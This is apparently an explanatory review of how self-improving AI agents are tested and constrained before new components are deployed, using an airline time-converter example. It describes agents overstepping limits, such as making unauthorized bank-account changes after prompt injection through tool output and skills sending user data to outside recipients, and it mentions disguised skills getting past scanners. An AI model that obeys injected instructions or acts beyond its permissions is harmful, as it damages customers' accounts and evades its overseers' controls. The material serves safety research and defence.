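Suppose designing a new agent costs $30 and raises accuracy from 60% to 66%, while the old and new agents both cost 2 cents per question. With the old agent, it would cost 2.2 cents to produce as many correct answers as the new one produces for 2 cents. The saving is 0.2 cents per question, so the design pays for itself after 15,000 questions. If the new agent cost 2.2 cents per question, the saving would disappear.

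El and colleagues found a break-even point on only two of the four datasets, at about 15,000 questions each, and only when the meta-agent ignored its earlier designs. On the other two, no amount of use would have justified the cost, partly because the new agents cost more to run. Prices and models have changed considerably since then, so the 15,000 figure is mainly of historical interest.

The calculation also includes the cost of producing a wrong answer but not the cost of its consequences. At an airline, one wrong ticket could easily cost more than the $30 design in the example. A helper that prevented even a few such mistakes could pay for itself quickly, provided it caused no new ones.

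### New agents outside their original domain

A design that works on one kind of task may fail on another. Jang and Kim (2026) studied this in *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* using AFlow and AgentDropout, two methods that adapt teams of agents to a set of training questions. AgentDropout removes agents and connections that seem unnecessary. They adapted each team to one of six domains and then tested it on all six.

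In the worst cases, an AgentDropout team that had adapted to true-or-false questions scored 72.5% on them but below 1% on legal, detective and science questions. The team often gave true-or-false answers even when a question required something else. AFlow teams that had adapted to the same true-or-false questions scored 34% to 38% in those three domains, so the scores also depended on the method.

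Other teams transferred well. The AgentDropout team for legal questions scored 41.8% on science, slightly more than the 38.9% of the team that had adapted to science, and it also did slightly better than the mathematics team on mathematics. The drop that So and colleagues report for the legal team, from 63.5% in its own domain to an average of 55.8% in the others, is misleading because the other domains include harder questions.

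In experiments, So and colleagues found that teams could answer correctly even when their members ignored their roles or one another's messages, presumably because the underlying model could solve the problem alone. In one case, an agent with the role of "Legal Text Extractor" tried to solve a physics problem. Roles still mattered, however. Replacing a team's roles with those from another domain lowered accuracy by an average of 13.0 points, compared with only 1.2 points for replacing its connections.

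So and colleagues did not test agents that use tools, but the same problem could mislead an airline that creates a new helper, such as a time converter. If the agent then books the right flight, it may have used the converter, or the flight's time may be one that would have caused no trouble without it. TimeEvo's early screening partly addresses this by counting a repair only if the new tool ran. But a tool can run without affecting the answer, so the airline would also need to repeat the same bookings without the converter.

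## Testing whether a new agent helps more than it harms

Suppose the airline has written a time converter and must decide whether to switch it on. It can test the converter on a sample of bookings, prove properties of its code, or release it and watch the results.

A sample shows how often the converter helps and harms on bookings like those in the sample. If it breaks none of 300 randomly chosen bookings that used to go well, the airline can be 95% confident that it breaks fewer than about 1% of such bookings. (A converter that broke 1% would have only a 5% chance of getting through all 300.)

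A proof covers every case, but only for a property that somebody has stated. The airline could compare the converter's output with a standard time-zone database for 200 airports and every hour of the next year. A computer can finish these 1.75 million comparisons quickly. They would prove that the converter turns UTC into local time correctly for that year, but not that the booking system returns UTC or that the agent uses the converted time sensibly.

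Proofs about whole agents are much harder. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which relies on such proofs, could in principle allow for uncertainty. According to *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025), the practical difficulty is modeling a complex learning system well enough and then finding the proof.

Monitoring after release can catch what the tests missed, but some customers suffer the mistakes first. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent "skills" (reusable procedures that an agent stores outside the model), treats monitoring as a regular stage in a skill's life, in which developers look for falling performance and then revise or retire the skill. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026) describes a system called PSN that undoes a change to its library if success on three recent tasks drops by more than 20%. One extra failure in three tasks is enough to trigger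 this, so bad luck can undo a good change. The check can also miss a harmful change, because a converter that spoils 5% of bookings has only a 14% chance of spoiling at least one of the three.

### Forms of admission test

An admission test is the check that a new component must pass before it joins the deployed system. Li's survey covers 124 papers on skill libraries and related systems, and sorts the tests they use into several forms:

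| Form | How it works | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Execution test | Run the component on test cases or in a simulated environment | Failures outside those cases |
| Model as judge | A language model scores the component against a rubric | Flaws in a component that happens to fit the rubric; changes in the judge's standards |
| Voting | Several models judge the component | Mistakes that the judges share |
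| Structural audit | Check the component's links and contracts with the rest of the library | Wrong results in the right format |
| Rollback check | Admit the component provisionally and remove it if recent tasks go worse | Harm that those tasks don't reveal |
| Record in use | Keep the component as long as it proves useful enough | Harm done before enough evidence accumulates |

(The weaknesses of voting and structural audits are inferences from how they work. Li discusses the other four, and also lists security reviews.)

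Because each form of testing has gaps, more capable systems increasingly add components in stages. The airline could run its converter for a week with the results hidden from the agent, compare them with the published timetable, and then turn the converter on for a small share of customers.

Some evidence suggests that a good admission test makes a large difference. Li reviews a system called CoEvoSkills, in which removing the verifier cut the pass rate from 71.1% to 41.1%. Jiang and colleagues cite a benchmark on which curated skills raised agents' pass rates by 16.2 percentage points, while skills the agents wrote themselves lowered pass rates by 1.3 points. The benchmark is weaker evidence for testing, because the curated skills may have had better authors as well as better checks.

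Skills written by people don't always help either. Another benchmark in Li's survey tested 49 public software-engineering skills on about 565 tasks. The average gain was 1.2%, 39 of the skills brought no improvement, and three made the agent worse. A test that only checks whether a skill works as described would miss both problems.

### The Two-Gate rule

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, work out how large the repairs must be to outweigh any damage elsewhere. Every task gets a score from 0 to 1. Let

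- Z be the current agent's failure rate;
- L be what the change adds to the overall average score through tasks that used to fail (the average gain on those tasks, multiplied by Z);
- D be the average size of the change in score on tasks that used to succeed, whether up or down;
- δ be the largest D that the designers allow.

Then

overall gain ≥ L − (1 − Z) × δ

This is the earlier net-gain calculation, assuming the worst-case harm. Each task counts towards both the failed and solved groups, in proportion to how often the agent fails or solves it.

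Suppose the agent fails 40% of its tasks and the allowed change is 5 points. Losses on the other 60% could then lower the overall score by up to 0.6 × 5 = 3 points, so the repairs must add more than 3 points overall to guarantee a net gain. This requires the average score on the failed tasks to rise by more than 3 / 0.4 = 7.5 points.

In practice, the designers have only estimates of these quantities. The Two-Gate rule accepts a change if the estimate of L is at least a threshold τ and the estimate of D is at most δ, where τ is high enough that

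τ − ε_L − (1 − Ẑ + ε_Z) × (δ + ε_D) > 0

Ẑ is the measured failure rate, and the three ε terms are allowances for measurement error in L, Z and D. If each allowance is 1 point, τ must exceed 1 + 0.61 × 6, or about 4.7 points. With allowances of 3 points, it must exceed 8 points. If the true errors stay within these allowances with 95% probability, the chance of adopting a change that doesn't improve the agent is at most 5%.

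Measuring D takes many runs. If an agent solves a task 80% of the time, two runs will give different results 32% of the time, so comparing single runs would show a large apparent change even if the agent stayed the same. D also counts improvements, so a candidate can fail the test by doing better on tasks that usually succeed.

An average can also hide serious damage to a small group. With an allowed change of 5 points, a new helper could ruin every booking for passengers travelling with infants, if those bookings made up 5% of the successful ones. Cai and colleagues give a stricter version that protects every group above a chosen size, but it needs more test data.

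### The ceiling

The better the agent already is, the less room there is for repairs to add anything. The rule nevertheless sets aside the same allowance for possible harm, and at some point the allowance is larger than any possible gain. The rule can accept a change only while

current average score < 1 − (1 − Z) × δ − error

For tasks that either succeed or fail, the average score is the success rate. With an allowed change of 5 points and perfect measurement, the rule rejects even a candidate that repairs every failure and breaks nothing if the success rate is already above about 95.2%. A total measurement error of 3 points lowers that ceiling to about 92.4%.

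The designers could lower δ, but then fewer candidates would pass the limit on change. Cai and colleagues instead propose the Measured-margin rule, which subtracts the losses measured for each candidate and ignores improvements on tasks that already succeeded. Suppose an agent succeeds 97% of the time, and a new helper adds 2 points through repairs and causes no measurable losses. The Two-Gate rule would set aside 0.97 × 5 = 4.85 points for possible harm and reject the helper. The Measured-margin rule would accept it if the allowance for error were less than 2 points.

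The closer the current average score is to perfect, though, the more testing is needed. Let u be the gap between the two. In the test design that Cai and colleagues analyse, the number of tasks and the number of runs per task both grow roughly with 1/u². Halving the gap therefore requires about four times as many tasks and four times as many runs per task, or about 16 times as many runs in total. They also prove that, in the worst case, the amount of testing needed for any reliable test must grow at least in proportion to 1/u. This lower bound is far below what the design they analyse requires, so a design that needs less testing may exist.

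### When the tasks change

These guarantees depend on customers continuing to make the same mix of requests. To allow for changes, Cai and colleagues subtract the accumulated drift in the task distribution, measured by total variation distance. If the distance is 0.02, each agent's average score could move by up to 2 points, so the new agent's lead over the old one could shrink by up to 4 points, enough to wipe out a small gain.

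The new agent may itself cause the drift. If customers hear that the airline's chat agent now handles complicated changes well, more of them will bring it complicated changes. Cai and colleagues have a correction for this as well, but to use it, the designers would need to know before release how far demand could shift.

A database migration is a more extreme case. If we count the state of the booking system as part of a task, the switch to UTC replaced nearly every flight-change task with a new one overnight. The drift is then so large that earlier guarantees about those tasks are useless, and the airline has to test again.

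### Good changes that failed the test

Cai and colleagues also ran an experiment on DS-1000, a benchmark of data-science programming problems. An agent built on a fixed language model made 288 attempts to improve its own harness, using three methods to generate changes. To pass, a change had to add at least 5 points through repairs and alter the average score on previously successful tasks by no more than 50 points, with enough confidence in both figures.

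Only two of the 288 attempts passed on the 48 validation tasks available in each setting. When the researchers ran the candidates on 56 other tasks, about a third appeared to meet the target. These were point estimates from three runs per task, so many of the successes may have been due to luck. But further runs confirmed that at least one rejected change was good, with an overall gain of at least 5.6 points on the 56 tasks at 95% confidence. In the original test, its repairs had seemed to add 14.6 points, but the lower confidence limit was 3.8, short of the required 5.

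This experiment shows how easily a small test can miss an improvement. It tests the Two-Gate rule only weakly, because the 50-point limit is so loose. By the paper's formula, repairs worth 5 points guarantee an overall improvement under that limit only if the agent fails more than 90% of its tasks.

### Testing many candidates

So far, the airline has tested one converter. A system that improves itself may test hundreds of components, which makes it more likely to accept a useless one by mistake. If a test accepts a useless component 5% of the time and the results are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of 20 useless components is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%.

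Many systems use a weaker test and keep any change that raises the score on a small set of tasks. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) measured the effects of this rule on small Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. A separate model proposed one edit to the system prompt per round, and each edit was tested on the same 40 school mathematics problems. When the models answered with some randomness and no large improvement was available, the rule accepted an average of 13 to 21 edits per run. On 120 separate problems, 72% to 100% of the accepted edits brought no gain. The smallest model ended up 4.9 points worse. The largest kept about 13 useless edits but was no worse overall, so the main harm there was a cluttered prompt.

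ZayxShawn's alternative, PACE, works like a series of bets:

1. The current agent and the candidate attempt the same problem. If both succeed or both fail, the result doesn't count.
2. A notional stake starts at 1. It grows by half each time only the candidate succeeds, and halves each time only the current agent succeeds.
3. The system accepts the candidate as soon as the stake reaches 20, and rejects it if the problems run out first.

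Eight wins in a row are enough to pass the threshold of 20, since 1.5^8 is about 25.6. With one loss, the candidate needs ten wins. Under TimeEvo's formula, four wins without a loss would be enough. If the candidate is no better than the current agent, each bet is fair at best, so the average stake never rises above 1, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. This holds however often the system checks the running total, which is why statisticians call such a test "anytime-valid". An ordinary test loses its guarantee if someone keeps checking the results and stops when they look good.

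In ZayxShawn's trials where one of the proposed edits was a large improvement, PACE accepted that edit every time and accepted no others. An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of problems did equally well. PACE's main advantage is that it can stop early when a candidate is clearly better.

The 5% limit applies to each candidate separately, as ZayxShawn acknowledges. Across 20 useless candidates, the chance of at least one false acceptance could be as high as 64%.

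### Spending an error budget

A system can limit the risk over a whole series of tests by setting a fixed error budget and dividing it among the tests. With a budget of 5%, the allowed false-acceptance rates for all the tests must add up to at most 5%. The chance of ever accepting a useless component is then at most 5%, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities.

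If the designers know that there will be 20 tests, they can allow 0.25% for each. If they don't know the number, the allowances must shrink fast enough that even an endless series stays within the budget. For the k-th test, Wu and colleagues use

α_k = δ / [k(k + 1)]

where δ is now the whole budget, not the allowed change in the Two-Gate rule. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, uses

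δ_k = δ_0 / [3.39 × k × log²(k + 1)]

where δ_0 is the budget, the logarithm is natural, and 3.39 is the number that makes the series add up to exactly δ_0. An obvious-looking version with 2 in place of 3.39 would overspend the budget by 69%. With a budget of 5%, the two schedules give these limits:

| Test | Wu and colleagues | Sengupta |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2.5% | 3.1% |
| 2nd | 0.83% | 0.61% |
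| 10th | 0.045% | 0.026% |
| 20th | 0.012% | 0.008% |
| 100th | 0.0005% | 0.0007% |

Before each test, Wu and colleagues' system fixes the candidate agent and the test, and reserves that test's share of the budget. A failed or interrupted test still uses up its share, and restarting the program must not reset the count. The test cases must not have been used to design the candidate, because that would inflate its results. The candidate must also be unable to change the test or the record of the budget.

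The drawback is that later candidates need much stronger evidence. With PACE's betting method, the first candidate under Wu and colleagues' schedule would need ten wins without a loss, and the twentieth would need 23. This would hardly affect an airline testing its third time converter on hundreds of wrong bookings, but it would affect a system looking for small general improvements. Wu and colleagues calculate that a candidate that wins 55% of its comparisons has a 29% chance of passing a test at the 5% level, with up to 512 comparisons. If it is the tenth candidate under the budget, its chance falls to less than 5%.

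In the experiments, having a proper test mattered more than the budget. One simulation repeatedly changed the settings of a numerical method, over 2,000 series of 40 rounds each. A quick check on eight comparisons, used alone, let through at least one change that didn't help in 76.5% of the series. Adding a proper test with the budget let none through and raised the final success rate from 75.8% to 77.7%, but took about nine times as much computation. A test at the ordinary 5% level, without any budget, also let none through. It took slightly less computation than the budgeted test and ended with a slightly higher success rate.

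In a second set of simulations, the budget cut the share of series with a false acceptance from about 3.5% to under 0.2%. But nearly all the false acceptances it prevented were of changes that had no effect, and it also rejected some useful changes, so the final results were worse. A budget makes more sense when even a harmless addition has drawbacks, or when one bad change could do serious damage.

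Wu and colleagues also tried the procedure on an image classifier. The first candidate gained 11.9 points in a test of 25,000 comparisons, and the system adopted it. The next candidate scored 0.4 points better during development but showed no gain in the test, so the system kept its current model.

### A budget for a coding agent

Sengupta applies the same idea to a language-model agent that fixes software. The underlying model doesn't change while the system adjusts its strategy, adds to a library of reusable procedures and edits its harness. Each decision produces a "certificate", a record of what the system decided and how much of the error budget it used.

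To test a harness edit, the system runs the old and new harnesses on the same tasks and calculates a cautious lower limit for the gain. It then subtracts an allowance for how the edit might change the agent's future data. Sengupta doesn't claim to have proved that the whole procedure works. The proofs for the individual statistical methods assume that the data come from outside the agent, but this agent produces much of its own.

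The reported results come from 52 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Using GLM 5.2, the system solved 28 tasks with its algorithms on and 24 with them off. Using GPT-5.5, it solved 34 with them on and 29 with them off. Each figure comes from a single run.

These runs left out the test for harness edits because one round took about 90 minutes, compared with about 7 for the rest of the system. When Sengupta ran that test alone with GPT-5.5, it accepted no edits, so the agent used the same harness as the control. The agent still solved 36 tasks, seven more than the control. If chance can produce a difference of seven, gains of four and five are weak evidence that the algorithms help, and they are no evidence about whether the test picks good harness edits.

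### Checks during construction and use

Budgets and paired tests suit a system that makes many changes to one agent. *Meta-Agent* (Xu and Tai, 2026) builds a new team of agents for each task, so it has no earlier version to compare the team with. Instead, it checks the team against written requirements, first while building it and again while the team works.

A planner splits the task into subtasks and writes a contract for each agent that specifies its inputs, its outputs and how to verify them. Another component writes the prompts and tool settings, and the system then checks that each agent has valid code and can start. Next, a verifier model simulates the agent on typical inputs and judges whether the results would meet the contract. If something is wrong, the system repeats only the responsible stage. For example, it searches again if knowledge is missing, or divides the task again if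 a contract is broken.

While the team works, a verifier checks each result before the next agent receives it. The system responds to a failure according to where it started:

- If an agent made a mistake with correct inputs, it tries again with feedback.
- If an earlier agent supplied bad inputs, that agent runs again first.
- If the division of the task was wrong, the system rebuilds the affected part of the team.

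Xu and Tai report that this improved success rates and recovery from errors compared with other multi-agent systems, and that the checks during construction were especially important, which makes sense when mistakes would otherwise pass from agent to agent. But a language model's simulation is weaker evidence than a real run, and all the checks depend on the contracts. If a contract asked for a departure time as a date followed by hours and minutes, "2026-11-13 18:15" would pass at every stage.

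### Where test cases for a new failure come from

All these methods need test cases with known answers, which are scarce when a failure is new. The airline's old test cases would be misleading, because the search results recorded before the migration show local time. The converter would shift those correct times by several hours and appear to break many bookings, so the airline would reject the right repair. The airline can reuse the customers' requests, but it has to repeat the searches on the migrated system.

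Complaints provide real failures with known answers, such as the customer who needed flight C and got flight A. But there are few complaints at first, so the published timetable is a much better source of test cases. A program could pick thousands of flights, look up their local departure times, and write requests to match. For example, a customer who must leave Los Angeles after five on that Friday should get flight C. To estimate the overall gain, the airline would have to choose flights in proportion to real searches. It should also add rare but difficult cases, such as flights that fall on a different date in UTC.

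The test set also needs bookings that already go well, such as those made using only tools that still return local time. These should produce the same results with and without the converter.

A language model could write some of the tests. In Sengupta's system, a model reads the description of a software bug and writes small programs that check for the correct behaviour. The system keeps a test only if it fails on the unrepaired code, since a test that already passes doesn't detect the bug. Another model then checks that the test fails for the reason given in the bug report. Writing such a test is often easier than fixing the bug.

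For the airline, this rule would discard a test that accepts flight A for the customer who wanted to leave after five, because the faulty agent already passes it. But the model still needs a correct description of the problem. If it were given only the fact that Los Angeles times were eight hours off in November, it might write tests that subtract eight hours all year. The unrepaired system would fail those tests, so the rule would keep them. A converter with the same mistake would then pass, and from March it would show every Los Angeles departure an hour too early.

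## Limiting what a new agent may do

The airline's time converter may be unfit to deploy even if statistical tests show that more customers get the right flight and nothing else gets worse. It might have access to the refund tool, which it never needs. It might read the free-text notes on a booking, where a stranger could have planted instructions. It might also change tickets itself, and the airline can't always reverse a change because someone else may have bought the old seat.

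Tests show only what a helper does on the test cases. A converter that never uses the ticket-changing tool in tests could still use it later, especially if an attacker chooses the input. If the converter has no access to the tool, it can't change a ticket, whatever it reads. But restricting access doesn't make the converter accurate, so the airline needs both tests and access limits.

### Better scores and more exposure to attack

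Li and Zhu (2026), in *Auditing Self-Evolution in Financial Agents*, examined whether learning from experience makes an agent easier to attack. Their agent ran on Qwen 3.7 Flash and used 11 tools in a simulated bank. They added one of three learning systems, none of which changes the model:

- SkillOpt edits a document of instructions and adopts a new version only if it passes a validation test.
- Agent Workflow Memory (AWM) turns successful runs into written workflows.
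- ReasoningBank stores lessons from successes and failures, and retrieves those from the most similar earlier task.

All three learned from the same 22 ordinary runs, which contained no attacks. Li and Zhu repeated the whole process three times with fresh runs. They then tested the agents on ordinary tasks and on tasks where a banking tool returned text containing hostile instructions, an attack called prompt injection. The agents had no defence against it. The results, in per cent, were:

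| Agent | Ordinary tasks solved | Attacked runs that read the hostile text | Attack success after reading it | Attack success overall | Runs with unauthorized account changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 74.1 | 82.0 | 60.5 | 49.6 | 58.3 |
| SkillOpt | 83.7 | 94.3 | 56.2 | 53.0 | 68.5 |
| ReasoningBank | 85.9 | 80.2 | 59.1 | 47.4 | 59.5 |
| AWM, original format | 31.9 | 29.9 | 65.3 | 19.5 | 21.7 |
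| AWM, adapted format | 75.6 | 90.9 | 63.3 | 57.5 | 71.4 |

Attacks succeeded only when the agent had read the hostile text, so the overall attack success rate is the share of runs in which the agent read it multiplied by the success rate in those runs. SkillOpt made the agent slightly better at resisting hostile text but much more likely to read it. If resistance had stayed the same, the increase in reading would have raised the overall attack success rate to 57%.

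The extra exposure probably came from SkillOpt's sensible instruction to look at past transactions and referenced files before acting. The share of attacked runs with at least one lookup rose from 86.7% to 97.0%, and some of those lookups returned hostile text. In one case that Li and Zhu examined, an added lookup came just before several unauthorized changes to the account. The agent already had all the tools involved, so a check for new permissions would have found nothing. The new instructions passed SkillOpt's own validation test in all three repetitions.

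Exposure and unauthorized changes rose in all three repetitions. Overall attack success rose in two and fell by 7.4 points in the third, so its increase is less certain. Counting only successful attacks would also have missed 62 of SkillOpt's 274 runs with unauthorized changes, because in those 62 the attacker's own goal failed but the agent still changed the account in a way the customer hadn't authorized.

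An agent can become more accurate without reading hostile text more often. ReasoningBank improved accuracy more than SkillOpt did, and its agent read hostile text slightly less often than the original agent.

AWM in its original format looked very safe because the agent did little. Its workflows contained formatting tags from another system, and in 380 of 540 runs the agent wrote its actions as text instead of calling a tool. When Li and Zhu removed the tags, the agent worked again and attacks succeeded almost three times as often. Security tests should therefore also report how many ordinary tasks the agent completes.

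The audit covers one main model, one simulated bank and 15 kinds of task. Li and Zhu also gave SkillOpt's instructions to DeepSeek V4 Flash, but that model already read the hostile text in every attacked run without them, so its exposure couldn't rise. The effect may be much larger or smaller in a real bank with defences.

### Permissions for the time converter

The converter needs to read the departure time and airport in a booking or search result, but it doesn't need to change bookings, issue refunds or read passengers' notes. If it is an ordinary function that takes a time and an airport code and returns another time, hostile text has almost no way to influence it. A language model instructed to convert times would be riskier, especially if it saw the whole booking.

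Much of the research on such limits concerns agent skills, which can include code as well as instructions. Metere (2026), in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, proposes that each skill carry a manifest, a signed list of the actions it may take. Possible entries include reading certain files, contacting a certain website and making a payment. Ordinary code between the model and its tools, called a gate, checks every call against the list. (The paper is inconsistent about unlisted actions. In one passage the gate refuses them, and in another it may ask a person.)

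Badhe, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills*, write the basic rule as

T_s ⊆ T_permitted

where T_s is the set of tools the skill declares and T_permitted is the set allowed in the current situation. If the airline allows only lookups during time conversion, a converter that also declares the ticket-changing tool can't start. Adding a tool to an existing helper, as OptAgent's orchestrator can, should trigger the same check.

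Developers often declare their skills' capabilities incorrectly. Wu, Li and Liu (2026), in *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills*, compared the declared and actual capabilities of 49,943 public skills and found at least one mismatch in 80.0% of them. They attribute 81.1% of the mismatches to oversights and the rest to hostile intent. An automated system that writes its own manifests could easily make similar mistakes.

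Even an accurate manifest may allow too much, because what a skill needs depends on the request. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill that tracks periods of concentrated work. When a user asks for a graph of the past week, the skill also sends the report to an outside recipient and collects details about the user's computer. To find such actions, SkillScope generates requests and replays them without the suspicious action. It counts the action as excessive if the request doesn't authorize it or the task still succeeds without it.

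By this standard, 6,590 of 68,312 public skills, or just under 10%, took excessive actions. SkillScope then rewrote skills so that these actions could run only when a request needed them. This cut excessive actions by 88.56%, and every task in the test still succeeded. The airline, for example, could use the same method to test whether the converter works without passengers' names.

Permissions limit only what the converter itself does. If it shifts times in the wrong direction, the main agent, which has permission to change tickets, will use the wrong times and put customers on the wrong flights.

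### Checking code and instructions before use

Static analysis examines a program without running it. For the converter, an analyser could list every tool, file and network address the code might use and compare the list with the manifest. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) presents a tool that issues a certificate if a skill can't exceed its declared permissions. The certificate covers only the kinds of behaviour the tool models.

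No analyser can predict exactly what every possible program will do, so a strict one rejects any code it can't analyse. It should accept a short time converter, but it could block useful programs that choose their tools while running. Attackers can hide code from less strict scanners. Badhe and colleagues cite a study in which disguised skills got past eight scanners more than 90% of the time.

Instructions in ordinary language are harder to check than code. *No Attack Required* (2026) points out that different agents, or the same agent on different runs, can interpret such a safety rule differently. For example, "Don't change a booking unless necessary" is a poor safeguard if it leaves the model to determine what is necessary.

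One solution is to translate the skill into formal statements that a program can check. For the airline, these might be:

- The converter reads the notes field.
- The notes field contains text from customers.
- The converter passes its output to the ticket-changing tool.

The airline could then add a rule that customers' text must not reach a tool that changes bookings unless a person confirms the action. A program can combine the three statements and find the violation. Badhe and colleagues describe a system that checks skills against rules of this kind. But if a language model does the translation and leaves out the notes field, the program will miss the violation.

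Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, avoids having to predict the model. The method assumes that the model may request anything, and proves that only declared actions can get through:

1. Static analysis finds every effect that the skill's scripts could have, possibly including some that never occur.
2. The gate rejects any tool call from the model that requires an undeclared permission.
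3. A solver searches short sequences of calls for one that breaks the rules. With ten permissions and one symbol for everything else, there are 11^8, or about 214 million, sequences of eight calls.

Metere has released code for all three steps, with 53 software tests and a demonstration on a sample skill. The tests and demonstration are much weaker evidence than a trial on many real skills would be. A successful proof would guarantee that the converter can't change tickets, but the converter could still return the wrong time.

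Helpers that are safe on their own can also be dangerous together. One might read passengers' details and another might send emails, so an attacker who controlled both could leak the details. *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* (2026) proposes summarizing what each skill can receive, produce and affect, then looking for dangerous paths between skills. The airline would have to repeat this check whenever it added a helper, even if the old ones hadn't changed.

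### Comparing the log with the bookings

Metere's correctness criterion for skills compares the changes that actually happened during a run with the log of actions that the system approved and carried out. After the run, every change must match an action in the log, and every logged action must match a real change.

If the log has one approved ticket change but two tickets have changed, a change bypassed the gate. If the log records a refund that never happened, the log is wrong or the refund failed without reporting an error. Comparing the log with what actually changed also catches an approved action that affected the wrong customer's ticket.

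The criterion compares only the type of action and its target, so it would miss the original UTC mistake. The agent had permission to change the customer's ticket, and the log records that it did. The log and the bookings match even though the customer is on flight A. Metere acknowledges that the criterion doesn't catch wrong content on the right target, or an agent that reads private data and leaks it.

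Metere tested the criterion in 27,000 simulated runs in which agents read, edited and deleted files. It detected every planted fault and raised no false alarms. But the planted faults were all of four kinds that the criterion catches by definition, so the test mostly confirms that the code works as intended. In another test, ten families of language models produced 4,816 hostile requests and 4,908 legitimate ones. A system that combined the criterion with other safeguards caught 76.3% of the hostile requests and blocked no legitimate ones. Metere says the missed requests were ones where the attacking model had failed to produce a real attack.

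### Approving one version at a time

Metere also proposes four levels of trust, which determine how often a person must approve an action that can't be undone:

| Level | Evidence | Listed actions that can't be undone |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified | None | Need approval every time |
| Declared | A trusted reviewer has examined the skill | Run without asking a person |
| Tested | The log also matched the real changes in every round of hostile testing | Run without asking a person, with the comparison repeated during use |
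| Formal | A program can check a proof that the skill stays within its permissions | Same as tested |

The experiments didn't measure whether these levels reduce the number of approvals to something people can manage, so that part is only a proposal.

Approval applies to one exact version of a skill. The system stores a hash, a short code calculated from the skill's contents, and any edit changes the hash. If an engineer adjusts the converter for daylight saving time, the new version has to pass the tests again. Agents also can't edit a skill while using it. But the hash doesn't cover the booking system. If the engineers switch that system back to local time, the unchanged converter will still be approved but will start giving wrong times.

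Permissions can also grow in stages. After a trial with hidden results, the airline could let the agent see the converted times but have a person confirm each ticket change that depends on them. The airline could then drop the confirmation for a small share of customers, and later for more.

If something goes wrong, the airline can switch off the converter or restore an older version, but neither step undoes changes already made to customers' tickets. For actions the system can reverse by itself, Metere suggests holding the change in a buffer until the system confirms or cancels it. This works for a database entry but not for an email. Removing the converter also brings back the original UTC problem, so the airline should send flight changes to its staff until it has a working replacement.

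### Who approves a new component

Automatic approval lets a repair help the next customer, but it may also let in something harmful. A human reviewer might notice the harm, but may take days to review the repair. Metere argues, plausibly but without measurements, that people who must approve every action soon approve everything out of habit.

*AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting agents write new skills during development but never letting them grant themselves permissions while working. Each skill would have to declare its needs, pass static analysis and tests, and receive a signature before use. A person would still confirm high-risk actions such as payments, partly so that somebody is responsible for them. Zhao and colleagues haven't tested the design.

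Zep, a company that sells memory systems for agents, approves new skills automatically by default. *Learning by Doing* (Chalef, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how its service learns skills from verified traces, which are records of tasks whose outcome a tool, a person or an outside system has confirmed. One language model drafts a skill and another checks each claim against the record. Scanners look for personal data and for instructions that came from a tool's output. Agents can start using a skill once it passes these and several other checks. If it fails one of the final checks, such as the one for conflicts with existing skills, it waits for a person to review it.

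A company can instead require human approval for every skill, or only for skills that involve certain tasks or tools. A person must always approve sharing a skill with another group of agents, and a program can't do so on their behalf. Zep also keeps old versions and labels each skill by the evidence behind it. A skill is provisional if one task supports it and corroborated if at least two do. It becomes established once the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its success rate passes a threshold. That lower end is only 51% after four successes in four uses, and 84% after 20 in 20.

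Automatic approval produced useful skills. Chalef and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 attempt tasks on three benchmarks, then gave the resulting skills to three cheaper models. Success rose by 4.5 to 18.8 points in all 26 combinations of model, reasoning effort and benchmark. Most of the gain came from tasks that Opus had already solved, so the results provide little evidence about new tasks.

Some skills also did harm. On a benchmark of 625 business tasks, each combination gained 73 to 94 tasks and lost 14 to 32. On another, the system merged the procedures for two similar tasks, one about songs a user had "liked and downloaded" and the other about songs "liked or downloaded", but kept only one of the rules. The success rate on those tasks fell for two combinations.

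A human reviewer might have noticed the conflict, but the experiments used only automatic approval. Chalef and colleagues didn't test how many harmful skills the scanners or human reviewers would catch. The results are therefore good evidence that automatic approval can be useful, but not that it is safe.

Reviewing every skill by hand would take a lot of time. Chalef and colleagues cite a study that found 157 malicious skills among 98,380 public ones. At ten minutes per skill, one person would need about 16,400 hours, or eight years of full-time work, to review them all. A company's own agents would produce far fewer skills, but the reviewer would still spend most of the time on harmless ones.

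Requiring approval only for certain tools is a reasonable compromise. The airline could approve read-only helpers automatically and have a person review any helper that can change tickets or issue refunds. But SkillOpt's extra lookups were read-only too, and a reviewer might well have approved an instruction to check past transactions before paying. The airline should also consider what a helper reads. It could automatically approve a converter that receives only times and airport codes, but a helper that reads customers' messages should first pass a test on messages containing hostile text.
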